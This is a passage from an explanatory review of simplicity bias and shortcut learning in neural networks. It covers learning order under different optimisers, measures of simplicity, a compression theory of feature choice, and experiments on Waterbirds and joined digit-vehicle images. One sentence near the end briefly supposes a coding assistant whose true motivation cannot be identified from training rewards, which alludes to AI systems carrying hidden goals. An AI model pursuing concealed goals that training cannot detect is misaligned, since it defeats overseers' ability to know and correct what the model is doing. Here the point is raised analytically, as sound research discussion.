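Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar difference in a small attention model that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, the model could also count in steps of −2, which it had not been trained on. SGD's advantage disappeared when they used the loss function that language models normally use, and also when they added either layer normalisation or extra layers between the attention layers, both of which are standard in language models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how Muon affects large language models.

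Adam, which is more widely used than Muon, may also make networks learn features less strictly one at a time. In diagonal linear networks, a simplified version of Adam follows the same equations as the simplified Muon, and in the digit experiment, networks trained with Adam could also rely on the pixel more than those trained with SGD. But Rahaman and colleagues found spectral bias in networks trained with Adam, so an optimiser can evidently remove one kind of order and keep another.

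Gangavarapu and colleagues studied a gentler change to the optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM first shifts the weights slightly to increase the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. In their linear attention model, this slows the learning of every feature but brings the learning times closer together. Because SAM requires a lot of computation, they tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They trained a small language model briefly, found the examples whose loss stayed high, and repeated or augmented those examples when fine-tuning larger models on mathematics. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They attribute the gain to a weaker simplicity bias, though extra training on hard examples might have helped even without that effect.

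### How small batches restore the sequence

Muon works well in practice, which is surprising if sequential learning helps networks generalise. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue that noise from small batches restores sequential learning.

In each direction, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient is 0.4 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With the full dataset, Muon moves equally far in both. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has the right sign about 66% of the time in the first direction and 54% in the second. Wrong steps cancel some of the right ones, so the average movement is 0.31 of a step in the first direction and 0.08 in the second. The direction with the larger gradient moves almost four times faster, much as it would with plain gradient descent.

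They tested this on a linear problem with five features and 2,000 examples. Muon learned the features in parallel when each step used all the examples, and one after another, strongest first, when each step used a single example. The theory accounts for only part of this. For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, it gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{a}\,(s-a)$$

after a rescaling of time. Near zero, $\sqrt{a}$ is much larger than $a$ (0.03 against 0.001), so strong features do grow faster but the weak ones don't wait nearly as long as they did in the experiment. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that their model of the noise is too simple. In their equations, adding layers separates the features further.

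Noise also affected which solution training reached. In one experiment, a diagonal linear network 20 layers deep had to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them non-zero, from 40 examples. Many sets of coefficients fit so few examples. Full-batch training with the sign of the gradient found a set that fit the examples but was wrong, with many non-zero coefficients, while training on one example at a time found the correct set.

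Batch size may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers on Muon, but in the digit experiment Muon still learned the pixel early with batches of only 64 images. How small a batch must be to restore the sequence probably depends on how noisy the task's gradients are.

For larger models, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix substantially uses. In an image classifier trained with Muon, the effective rank of the matrices that control attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the step size to match. These measurements are of the finished models, so they don't show the order in which either model learned its features.

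## What counts as simple

In work on spectral bias, a function is simple if it varies slowly. Researchers have also measured simplicity by how closely a network's predictions match those of a linear classifier, which statistics of the data the network uses, how briefly its function can be described, and how few inputs the function depends on. These measures often agree, but a function can be simple by one and complex by all the others.

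### Linear classifiers and low-order statistics

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, this amounts to drawing a straight line between the classes. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks begin by behaving like linear classifiers. Comparing accuracies wouldn't settle this, because two classifiers that are both 70% accurate may be right about different images. They used mutual information instead, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

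$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ is the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ is the true label. The first term is how much information the network's prediction gives about the label, and the second is how much it gives once we know the linear classifier's prediction. The difference $\mu$ is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier can account for.

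In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into two groups of five classes each. When the network had become as accurate as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the information the network's predictions gave about the labels. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for only 31%. They then replaced the linear classifier with networks of two, four and six layers. An 18-layer network seemed to match each of these in turn before going beyond it, although the stages were less distinct for the larger ones. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that some linear classifier mostly agrees with the early network, not that the network's own boundary is straight. They also leave open which measure of complexity rises during training.

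Simplicity can also be defined by the statistics of the data rather than by the function. The first-order statistics of a set of images are each pixel's average value. The second-order statistics are the covariances, which measure how much each pair of pixels brightens and darkens together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at a time. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed a distributional simplicity bias, meaning that networks learn to use lower-order statistics before higher-order ones.

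One experiment tested whether networks learn simple statistics before complex ones by using fake copies of a set of photographs. The crudest copy matched the photographs' means and covariances for each class but had no other structure, so its images looked like coloured noise. One network trained on the real photographs and another, with the same starting weights, trained on the noise. When tested on real photographs, the two were equally accurate for about the first 50 steps of training, which suggests that the first network had used only means and covariances during that time. With more realistic copies from two image generators, the match lasted about 1,000 steps for one and 2,000 for the other. A network that had already trained on a different set of photographs learned in the same order, so the order doesn't depend on random starting weights.

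In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. They edited photographs of one class until the means and covariances matched those of another, changing the pixels so little that a person would still see the original object. After 1,024 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% for guessing. With further training, the networks mostly stopped making this mistake. According to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), networks that generate images by removing noise also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

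The two measures can conflict even for a single artificial neuron. Refinetti and colleagues trained one to separate points drawn from two rectangles. Its boundary was a straight line throughout training, so by the linear measure it never became more complex. But the angle of the line depended at first only on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

### Short descriptions and few inputs

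The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No procedure can calculate this length in general, so researchers approximate it, for example by how well the function's list of outputs compresses. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the probability of getting a function $f$ from randomly drawn weights has an upper limit of the form

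$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. The limit therefore falls exponentially as the description gets longer.

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network can represent nearly all of them. If every function were equally likely, a few million samples would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly, and all the common ones had short descriptions. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They did not train the networks, so the result does not show which functions a network learns first.

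A function can also be simple because it depends on only a few of its many inputs, or more generally on a few directions in the input space. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study how long such functions take to learn. For inputs that are each 1 or −1, any function is a sum of products of inputs, such as

$$f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

A network can learn this function in stages. Once it has found $x_1$, the next product adds only $x_2$, and the one after that adds only $x_3$. The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once when it learns the products in the best order. The leap of $f$ is 1. The function $g = x_1x_2x_3$ depends on the same three inputs but has a leap of 3, because it has no simpler terms for the network to learn first.

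Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for random inputs with no preferred direction, training time grows roughly as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. For $d = 100$, this gives $100^2 = 10{,}000$ for $f$ and $100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$ for $g$, ignoring constants. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks learning one class of functions, under further technical assumptions. In that setting, the network learns the relevant variables one group at a time, moving from one saddle point of the loss to the next.

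The parity function in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the product of ten inputs, has a very short description, "multiply the inputs", but is not simple by the other measures. A linear classifier can do no better than chance on it, the inputs have the same means and covariances for both labels, and the leap is 10. The network in that experiment didn't learn it, so a function that is easy for a person to state is not necessarily simple for a network. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that different approximations of complexity correlate but don't always capture the same regularities.

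### Learned early or kept at the end

Researchers use "simplicity bias" to mean either that networks learn simple functions early in training or that training ends with a simple function. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose someone repeatedly draws random weights for a network until it fits the training data. By the estimate above, the result would probably be one of the simpler functions that fit, but there would be no order of learning.

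Nakkiran and colleagues describe a network that learns a simple function early in training and ends with a complex one. The inputs are points in a disc, a wavy curve divides the two classes, and 10% of the labels are deliberately wrong. The network first draws an almost straight boundary, then bends it to follow the curve, and finally adds small detours around individual points to fit the wrong labels. Describing those detours would take a long list of exceptions. The early function was a good guide to the shape of the classes but not to the final function.

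Whether the early function survives inside the later one depends on the test. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks retain the early linear classifier even after fitting all the training data, whereas Belrose and colleagues found that networks lose the ability to classify images by their means and covariances. The two findings are compatible. The measure $\mu$ shows that the final network still correctly classifies the real images that the linear classifier got right, but the network could be using quite different features to do so. Images that contain only low-order statistics would reveal that change.

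The same ambiguity probably explains an apparent contradiction about the optimiser SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation). Gangavarapu and colleagues reported that SAM weakens simplicity bias, because it makes a model learn its features at more similar times. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, conclude that SAM strengthens it, but they analyse where training can settle.

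Suppose a network has reached a solution and its weights are then disturbed slightly. If many examples depend on the same feature, the disturbance raises the loss on all of them, and almost any small batch will push the weights back. If the network has memorised each example with a separate unit, most batches won't include the example needed to correct the disturbed unit. SGD therefore tends to leave the memorising solution and stay at the one with shared features, and SAM is even less likely to stay at the memorising one. The theory covers only small disturbances near a solution, and Chang and Khanna apply it to two-layer networks. SAM could well even out the order of learning and still make a simple final solution more likely.

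### Paying for a complex feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a simple feature for a complex one. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a model that predicts labels from images, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the model's guesses. If the model gives the right label a probability $q$, that label costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 1 bit for a coin flip and about 0.15 bits for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. The total is

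$$J = L + N c$$

where $L$ is the number of bits that describe the model, $N$ is the number of examples and $c$ is the average cost per label. The theory predicts that a network trained on $N$ examples will rely on the features whose model has the lowest total.

Take the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. All the costs that follow are invented. A model that reads the hospital's marker takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label, about what one would expect from a feature that is right 85% of the time. A model that recognises signs of the disease takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.2 bits per label, which corresponds to about 97%. The second model becomes cheaper when its saving on the labels exceeds its extra description cost:

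$$N^* = \frac{5{,}000-200}{0.6-0.2} = 12{,}000$$

Below 12,000 X-rays the network should use the marker, and above that the signs of disease.

More data can also favor a model that generalizes worse. Suppose a third model combines the signs of disease with hundreds of small details that reveal which scanner, ward and operator produced the image. It takes 30,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per label. It needs fewer bits in total than the model of the disease once $N$ exceeds $25{,}000/0.1 = 250{,}000$, but it will fail at a new hospital.

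| X-rays | Hospital marker | Signs of disease | Disease plus scanner details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **800** | 5,200 | 30,100 |
| 12,000 | **7,400** | **7,400** | 31,200 |
| 50,000 | 30,200 | **15,000** | 35,000 |
| 250,000 | 150,200 | **55,000** | **55,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 600,200 | 205,000 | **130,000** |

*Total cost in bits, from the invented figures; the lowest in each row is in bold.*

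The switch comes later if the shortcut is more accurate. With a marker that leaves only 0.3 bits per label, the network would need 48,000 X-rays to switch instead of 12,000. If the marker predicted the labels exactly as well as the signs of disease, the saving would be zero, and more data of the same kind would never cause the switch. The developers would need to add X-rays on which the two features predict different labels.

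Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit is at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so in 75% of the images. In another version, the shape indicated the right answer in only 85% of the images, and they added a watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the edge of the image. The watermark showed which of two colour codes applied, so the watermark and colour together determined the answer, but the network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns to use the watermark.

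They trained new networks to convergence on datasets of different sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. In the first version, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour and networks trained on larger ones relied on shape. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and networks trained on the largest datasets relied on the watermark. They also varied the noise in each feature and the number of watermark patterns. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and used some of both features near the switching point, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other.

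The result is impressive, but it rests on a particular meaning of "simple". To estimate how many bits a feature takes to describe, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess cost of the labels until the network had seen enough examples to predict them well:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i)\right]$$

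Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the right label for example $i$ after training on the examples before it, and $p_N$ is the same for the fully trained network. A simple feature is one that the network can learn from few examples, so explaining quick learning by this kind of simplicity would be circular. Predicting which of several available features a network will use isn't circular, because simplicity was measured in networks that had only one feature available. But the experiments cover only small networks and toy images, in which the features are easy to separate.

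$N$ is the size of the dataset, not the number of training steps. Each network in the experiment trained until it stopped improving, so the results are about how the final function depends on the amount of data. They don't show that a single network switches from using colour to using shape as it trains.

Description length also depends on what the network has already learned. A network that can recognise lungs needs fewer extra bits to learn the signs of pneumonia. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on broad data before a model learns a specific task, lets models learn complex features from less data in this way. A feature that would be complex for a network with random weights may therefore be simple for a language model trained on many texts about it.

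### What language models learn first

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that has learned only how common each token is will always predict the same few tokens. If it has also learned which pairs are common, it can predict "York" after "New". Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer groups correspond exactly to the first-order, second-order and higher-order statistics of images. If the distributional simplicity bias holds, language models should therefore learn these frequencies in that order.

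They tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for which the research group EleutherAI has published checkpoints from throughout training. They generated one kind of text by drawing each token at random according to its overall frequency, independently of its neighbours. In a second kind, each token depended only on the one before it. A model that has learned only single-token frequencies will predict the first kind as well as possible. The models' loss reached its lowest point on the first kind of text before it did on the second, both within the first few hundred training steps. Repeated runs with different random starting points, up to ten for the smaller models, gave nearly the same curves.

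After that, the models got worse at both kinds of text until about step 1,000, probably because they had begun to predict structure that random text doesn't have. Later they improved again. As the largest model improved, its loss became lower for tokens further into a sequence than for earlier ones. It had apparently begun to infer the statistics of the artificial text from the tokens it had already seen, which is called in-context learning. The late improvement was therefore not a return to the early function, though someone who measured only the loss on random text might think it was.

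Biderman and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions correlated with single-word frequencies very early in training, then with the frequencies of word pairs, then of triples, across several model sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen found that language models form a subnetwork for word pairs early in training. Chen and colleagues studied longer structure and found that models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly. By changing when this happened, they confirmed that it leads to a later jump in grammatical ability.

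Patterns longer than a few words have no obvious ranking from simple to complex. The evidence supports a regular learning order for short sequences and for a few dependencies, such as the one between syntax and grammar, but not for broader abilities or tendencies.

### Simple patterns and common patterns

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns occur most often, and favor simple ones only because those are common in natural data.

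The idea that models learn frequent features first fits the evidence from language models well. A word is at least as common as any pair or triple that contains it, so a model that learned strictly by frequency would go from words to pairs to triples, as language models do. The two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues gives some further support, since it learns a feature sooner when more examples involve it.

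But networks also learn simple patterns first when simple and complex patterns are equally common. In the sine-wave experiments of Basri and colleagues, for example, networks learned slow waves first, even though the slow waves had no more training points than the fast ones.

The functions $f$ and $g$ both contain the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the same weight, and their inputs are equally random, so the product is equally common in both. If the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues is right, a network with 100 inputs still learns the product about a hundred times faster as part of $f$, where simpler terms lead up to it, and how often the product occurs can't explain that difference.

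The digit experiments are harder to interpret. Networks trained on small datasets preferred the colour shortcut even though it agreed with the label less often than the shape did, which seems to count against the frequency explanation. But the explanation could still hold if each handwritten variant of a digit counts as a separate pattern, because each variant is rare while each of the two colours appears in a large share of the images. The watermark has the same problem, because doubling the number of patterns makes each of them half as common. If "pattern" means a specific variant, a complex feature is more or less one that consists of many rare variants, and frequency becomes another measure of simplicity.

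For language, one could separate the two explanations by looking at exceptions to the usual correlation between simplicity and frequency. The phrase "all rights reserved" is far more common on the web than the word "aardvark". If frequency alone determines what a model learns first, it should learn to complete the phrase before it learns how often "aardvark" occurs. Belrose and colleagues report averages over all single tokens and all pairs, which can't show whether this happens.

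## Shortcut learning and which features get used

In shortcut learning, a network relies on the wrong feature, although a feature it learns early may well be the right one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions of a shortcut. One, which they attribute to Geirhos and colleagues (2020), is a feature that gives high accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails when conditions change. Another is a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, and the third is a feature that can be disrupted by slightly and deliberately altering the input. The Geirhos definition is the easiest to apply, since one can change the conditions and measure accuracy again.

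Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises details specific to its training set and does badly even on new examples of the same kind. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals would do well on new X-rays from the same hospitals, so the usual test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem.

A shortcut also doesn't have to be simple, as the watermark in Marty and colleagues' digit experiments shows. And a simple feature can be the core one, such as colour when the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

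Li and colleagues measure shortcuts with pairs of inputs. If a digit classifier tends to separate digits that differ only in colour and to group digits that differ only in shape, then colour is a shortcut relative to shape. They prove that any network that makes some mistakes on a task with a core feature relies on at least one shortcut in this sense. Their definition is broad enough to count the network's own output as a feature, which makes the result less alarming than it sounds.

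### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties that affect which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how well a feature alone predicts the label on the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In the pneumonia example, the hospital's marker is less predictive than the signs of disease but probably much more available.

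An ideal classifier would ignore availability, or how easy a feature is to extract. Suppose two features each point to one of two equally common labels, one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the more predictive feature, so the ideal classifier follows it and is right in 69% of those cases. Making the less predictive feature larger or brighter wouldn't change this. A network that follows the less predictive feature because it is more available has a shortcut bias.

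Researchers can vary a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Hermann and colleagues varied availability in synthetic data by changing how much of an image was related to the feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, put a patch in the corner of 95% of handwritten digits below 5 and 5% of the rest, then enlarged the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. This increased its availability without changing its predictivity.

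They measured availability with the kernel $K$, whose entries give how far a correction on one example also moves the output on another. If $g$ is the list of labels (1 or −1) that a feature would assign to the examples, its availability is

$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert}$$

where $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. Take two inputs with a kernel value of 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. A feature that gives both the same label has an availability of almost 1, and one that gives them different labels has an availability of about 0.05. Under the kernel approximation, the network learns the more available feature faster.

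The kernel is specific to a network and a point in training, so availability depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. For a randomly initialized network, the shortcut label was more available than the true one both early and late in training, and the network came to depend on the shortcut. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the true label was more available throughout, and the network's predictions followed it more closely. ImageNet includes cats and dogs, so the pretrained network had already learned much of what it needed to tell them apart.

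Pretraining doesn't always help this much. Waterbirds is a dataset that places pictures of birds on backgrounds, and in its training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. After training on it, a pretrained network gave these answers on test photographs:

| Photograph | Share labelled "waterbird" |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93% |
| Waterbird on land | 47% |
| Landbird on water | 24% |
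| Landbird on land | 1% |

The network evidently used both the bird and the background. If it had used only the bird, it would have given the same answers on both backgrounds, and if it had used only the background, it would have labelled every bird on water a waterbird and no others.

### Digits joined to vehicles

In some artificial datasets, networks rely on the shortcut completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half of the image was enough to determine the class.

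Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier on 50,000 such images. To test which half a network used, they scrambled one half at a time by replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which broke its connection with the label. They scored each network on how well it ranked images of one class above images of the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every network still scored 1.00 with the vehicles scrambled, but scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 with the digits scrambled. The results were the same for three choices of digits and photographs.

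GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone, so they weren't too hard to learn. But the digits were more available, and once a network had learned them, learning the vehicles could hardly reduce its loss any further.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one is more accurate. Shah and colleagues tested this with lists of 50 numbers. One number separated the two classes with a single threshold but was ambiguous for a tenth of the examples, so a classifier that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. On each of the other 49 numbers, the classes alternated in seven separate bands, and any one of these numbers predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained without the ambiguous number learned the bands and reached about 100% accuracy on test examples. When the ambiguous number was present,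 networks relied on it alone and reached only 94% to 95%, even with the best of 180 training settings. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently overfitted by memorising many of the ambiguous cases instead of learning the bands. Starting from a network that already used the bands reduced the problem.

Averaging the predictions of several networks didn't help either. In a version where the simple number was right only 75% of the time, groups of up to ten networks were still only 75% accurate, because every network relied on that number and made the same mistakes.

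Li and colleagues found a less extreme result on digits with a colour shortcut. Their network learned colour quickly, but digit shape became dominant later in training, and smaller batches weakened the reliance on colour. Shah and colleagues tried batches of only four examples, but their networks still didn't use the bands. The results may differ because batch noise can shift a network's reliance between features only after it has begun to learn both. Li and colleagues' theory does assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

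Training for longer doesn't reliably help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* used a similar dataset of digits joined to photographs, and out-of-distribution accuracy didn't rise in the later stages of training.

These datasets make shortcut learning easy to measure, but they also make it unusually likely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have used partly artificial images for such demonstrations because the features are easier to define. Telling a 0 from a 1 is among the easiest image classification tasks, and in the joined images the digit always matches the label. The Waterbirds result, where the network used both the bird and the background, is probably more typical of photographs.

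### Represented but unused

Scrambling half of an image shows whether that half affects the network's output, but not whether the network contains information about that half that it fails to use. If it does, a small adjustment might be enough to repair the network.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) examined a small four-layer network trained on the joined images. Yunis used a singular value decomposition to split each layer's weights into directions, then ranked the directions by singular value. In the first layer, the top two directions detected digits and picked up little signal from the vehicle half of the images.

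Yunis then retrained the network from scratch, blocking the earlier network's top few directions by removing any component along them from the gradient and the weights at every step. He added the new network's leading directions to the blocked list and repeated the process. In the early rounds, exchanging the digits between classes made nearly every answer wrong, while exchanging the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles produced errors on more than 60% of images. The same data and architecture could therefore produce a network that used the vehicles, but only after Yunis had blocked the easier ways of using the digits. The later networks were also less accurate on ordinary held-out images.

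Training with Muon didn't lead the network to use the vehicles, even though it lets linear networks learn strong and weak features in parallel. Perhaps the network finished learning the digits before it had made much progress on the vehicles.

To test for unused information, Yunis trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input, to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks. Its accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty on the second figure was 3.9 points, so the difference is suggestive at best. Networks that ignored the vehicles in their output still carried some information about them. But Yunis cautions that the probe was nearly as large as the original network and may have learned much of the distinction itself.

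Last-layer retraining is a more practical version of this test. It refits only a trained network's final layer, which maps features to a label, using data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the network had already represented the core feature but had given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method in 2022 and claimed in their paper's title that it is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations.

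Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a way to measure how much retraining can recover. Let $E_s$ be the error of a network trained on data with a shortcut, $E_c$ the error of one trained on clean data, and $E_r$ the error after retraining the shortcut network's final layers on clean data. All three are errors on clean test images. Then

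$$E_s - E_c = (E_s - E_r) + (E_r - E_c)$$

For example, suppose $E_s$ is 25%, $E_r$ is 11% and $E_c$ is 5%. The shortcut adds 20 percentage points of error. Retraining removes 14 of them, which were due to how the final layers used the features. The other 6 remain because the earlier layers don't supply the core features as well as a clean network's would. Tsoy and Konstantinov call these 6 points "forgetting", but the earlier layers may never have learned those features, since the comparison is with a different network.

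They applied this to four architectures and three datasets: Waterbirds, photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender, and small photographs with a digit blended into the corner as a watermark. They moved the dividing line between the retrained part and the rest across each network's six blocks of layers. No single block accounted for the whole effect. The blocks nearest the input contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later blocks mostly by forgetting core features.

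This suggests that last-layer retraining often leaves some of the damage in place. The evidence is indirect, because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the clean and shortcut versions of the layers side by side, whereas last-layer retraining starts from a finished network. They also found that the location of the damage varied considerably with the dataset and architecture, and concluded that developers will need to choose which layers to adjust case by case.

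### Is a shortcut always learned first?

Shortcuts are often learned early, and the kernel account gives one reason. Lim and colleagues analyse data that fall into clusters, most of them examples where the shortcut works and a few of them exceptions. For a network without an activation function, each cluster corresponds to an eigenfunction of the kernel, which is an eigenvector extended to a continuous range of inputs. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, cluster $k$ has the eigenvalue

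$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in the cluster and $\sigma^2$ is how widely examples scatter around the cluster centres. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

Once training has finished, the weight on each cluster's direction has the size

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

Suppose each class has one large cluster with 45% of all the data, where the shortcut works, and one small cluster with 5%, where it doesn't. If there is almost no scatter, the network learns the large clusters nine times faster, but every weight ends up close to 1, and the trained network handles the small clusters as well as the large ones.

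With a scatter of $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the large clusters have eigenvalues of 0.65 and the small ones 0.25, so the network learns the large ones only 2.6 times faster. Yet the final weights are now 0.69 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. The network gets about 33% of the exceptions and 6% of the other examples wrong.

More scatter therefore narrows the gap in learning speed but widens the gap in final influence. The shortcut's early lead and its greater final influence both come from the size of its clusters, and the first does not cause the second. A network that reached the best linear solution directly would have the same bias.

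The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues chose the "shortcut label" for Waterbirds based on the trained network's predictions for each combination of bird and background, so the predictions were bound to resemble that label. Even so, the predictions matched the shortcut label only slightly more often than the true label (83% versus 82%). The shortcut label was also more available on average, but the difference varied between runs.

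Lim and colleagues also found a shortcut that appeared late in training. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from random starting weights. Early in training, the network's answers matched the true labels better than the backgrounds. Although the background label had lower availability than the true label throughout training, the finished network's answers on test photographs matched the backgrounds better than the birds.

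The network's early predictions matched the true labels better than the backgrounds because it began by classifying every bird as a landbird. This was right for 78% of the birds but matched only half of the backgrounds, since half of the test photographs had water in them. The network thus learned to use the background after it had learned another shortcut, predicting the majority class. The experiment doesn't show that the network recognised birds before it used backgrounds, but it does show that a finished network can rely on a feature it didn't use early in training.

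### Finding shortcuts from early mistakes

If a network learns a shortcut first, its early mistakes are probably on examples where the shortcut fails. Some training methods use these mistakes to find such examples without anyone having to label them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated many times. *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side. It pushes one to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, and gives more weight in the other's training to examples that are hard for the first.

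Suppose that 1,000 training photographs contain 780 landbirds and 220 waterbirds, and that 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 741 | 39 |
| Waterbirds | 11 | 209 |

If the first network relies only on the background, it misclassifies 50 images, the 39 landbirds on water and the 11 waterbirds on land. Suppose the developers repeat these images until each appears 19 times. The second network is then trained on 741 landbirds and 209 waterbirds on each background, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird.

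The result is different if the first network still classifies every bird as a landbird, as happened in the experiment with smaller birds. Its mistakes are then the 220 waterbirds, 209 of them on water. The same repetition produces 4,960 examples, and the background matches the bird in 4,712 of them, which is still 95%. The second network trains on a larger share of waterbirds, but the background predicts the type of bird just as well as it did for the first. Stopping the first network later might fix this, but only if the network has by then begun to use the background and has not yet memorised the exceptions.

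Early mistakes can have other causes. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late, so an early network's mistakes will include mislabelled examples, and repeating these examples teaches the second network the wrong labels. A pretrained network may learn the core feature first, in which case its early mistakes are just difficult examples. Yunis objects that such methods ignore any further information in the examples the first network got right.

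That objection matters most when the shortcut is never wrong in training. A network that has learned the digits makes no mistakes on the joined images, so there are no exceptions to repeat, even though every image also contains a vehicle it could have used. Likewise, if all four of the coding assistant's possible motivations earn full reward on every training task, no early failure will show which one it has.

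## How an early feature holds back a later one

Once a network has learned to classify the joined images by their digits, learning the vehicles would barely reduce its loss. One feature already accounts for the training examples, so the other features receive too little training signal to develop. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) formally defined it.

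### Where the signal goes

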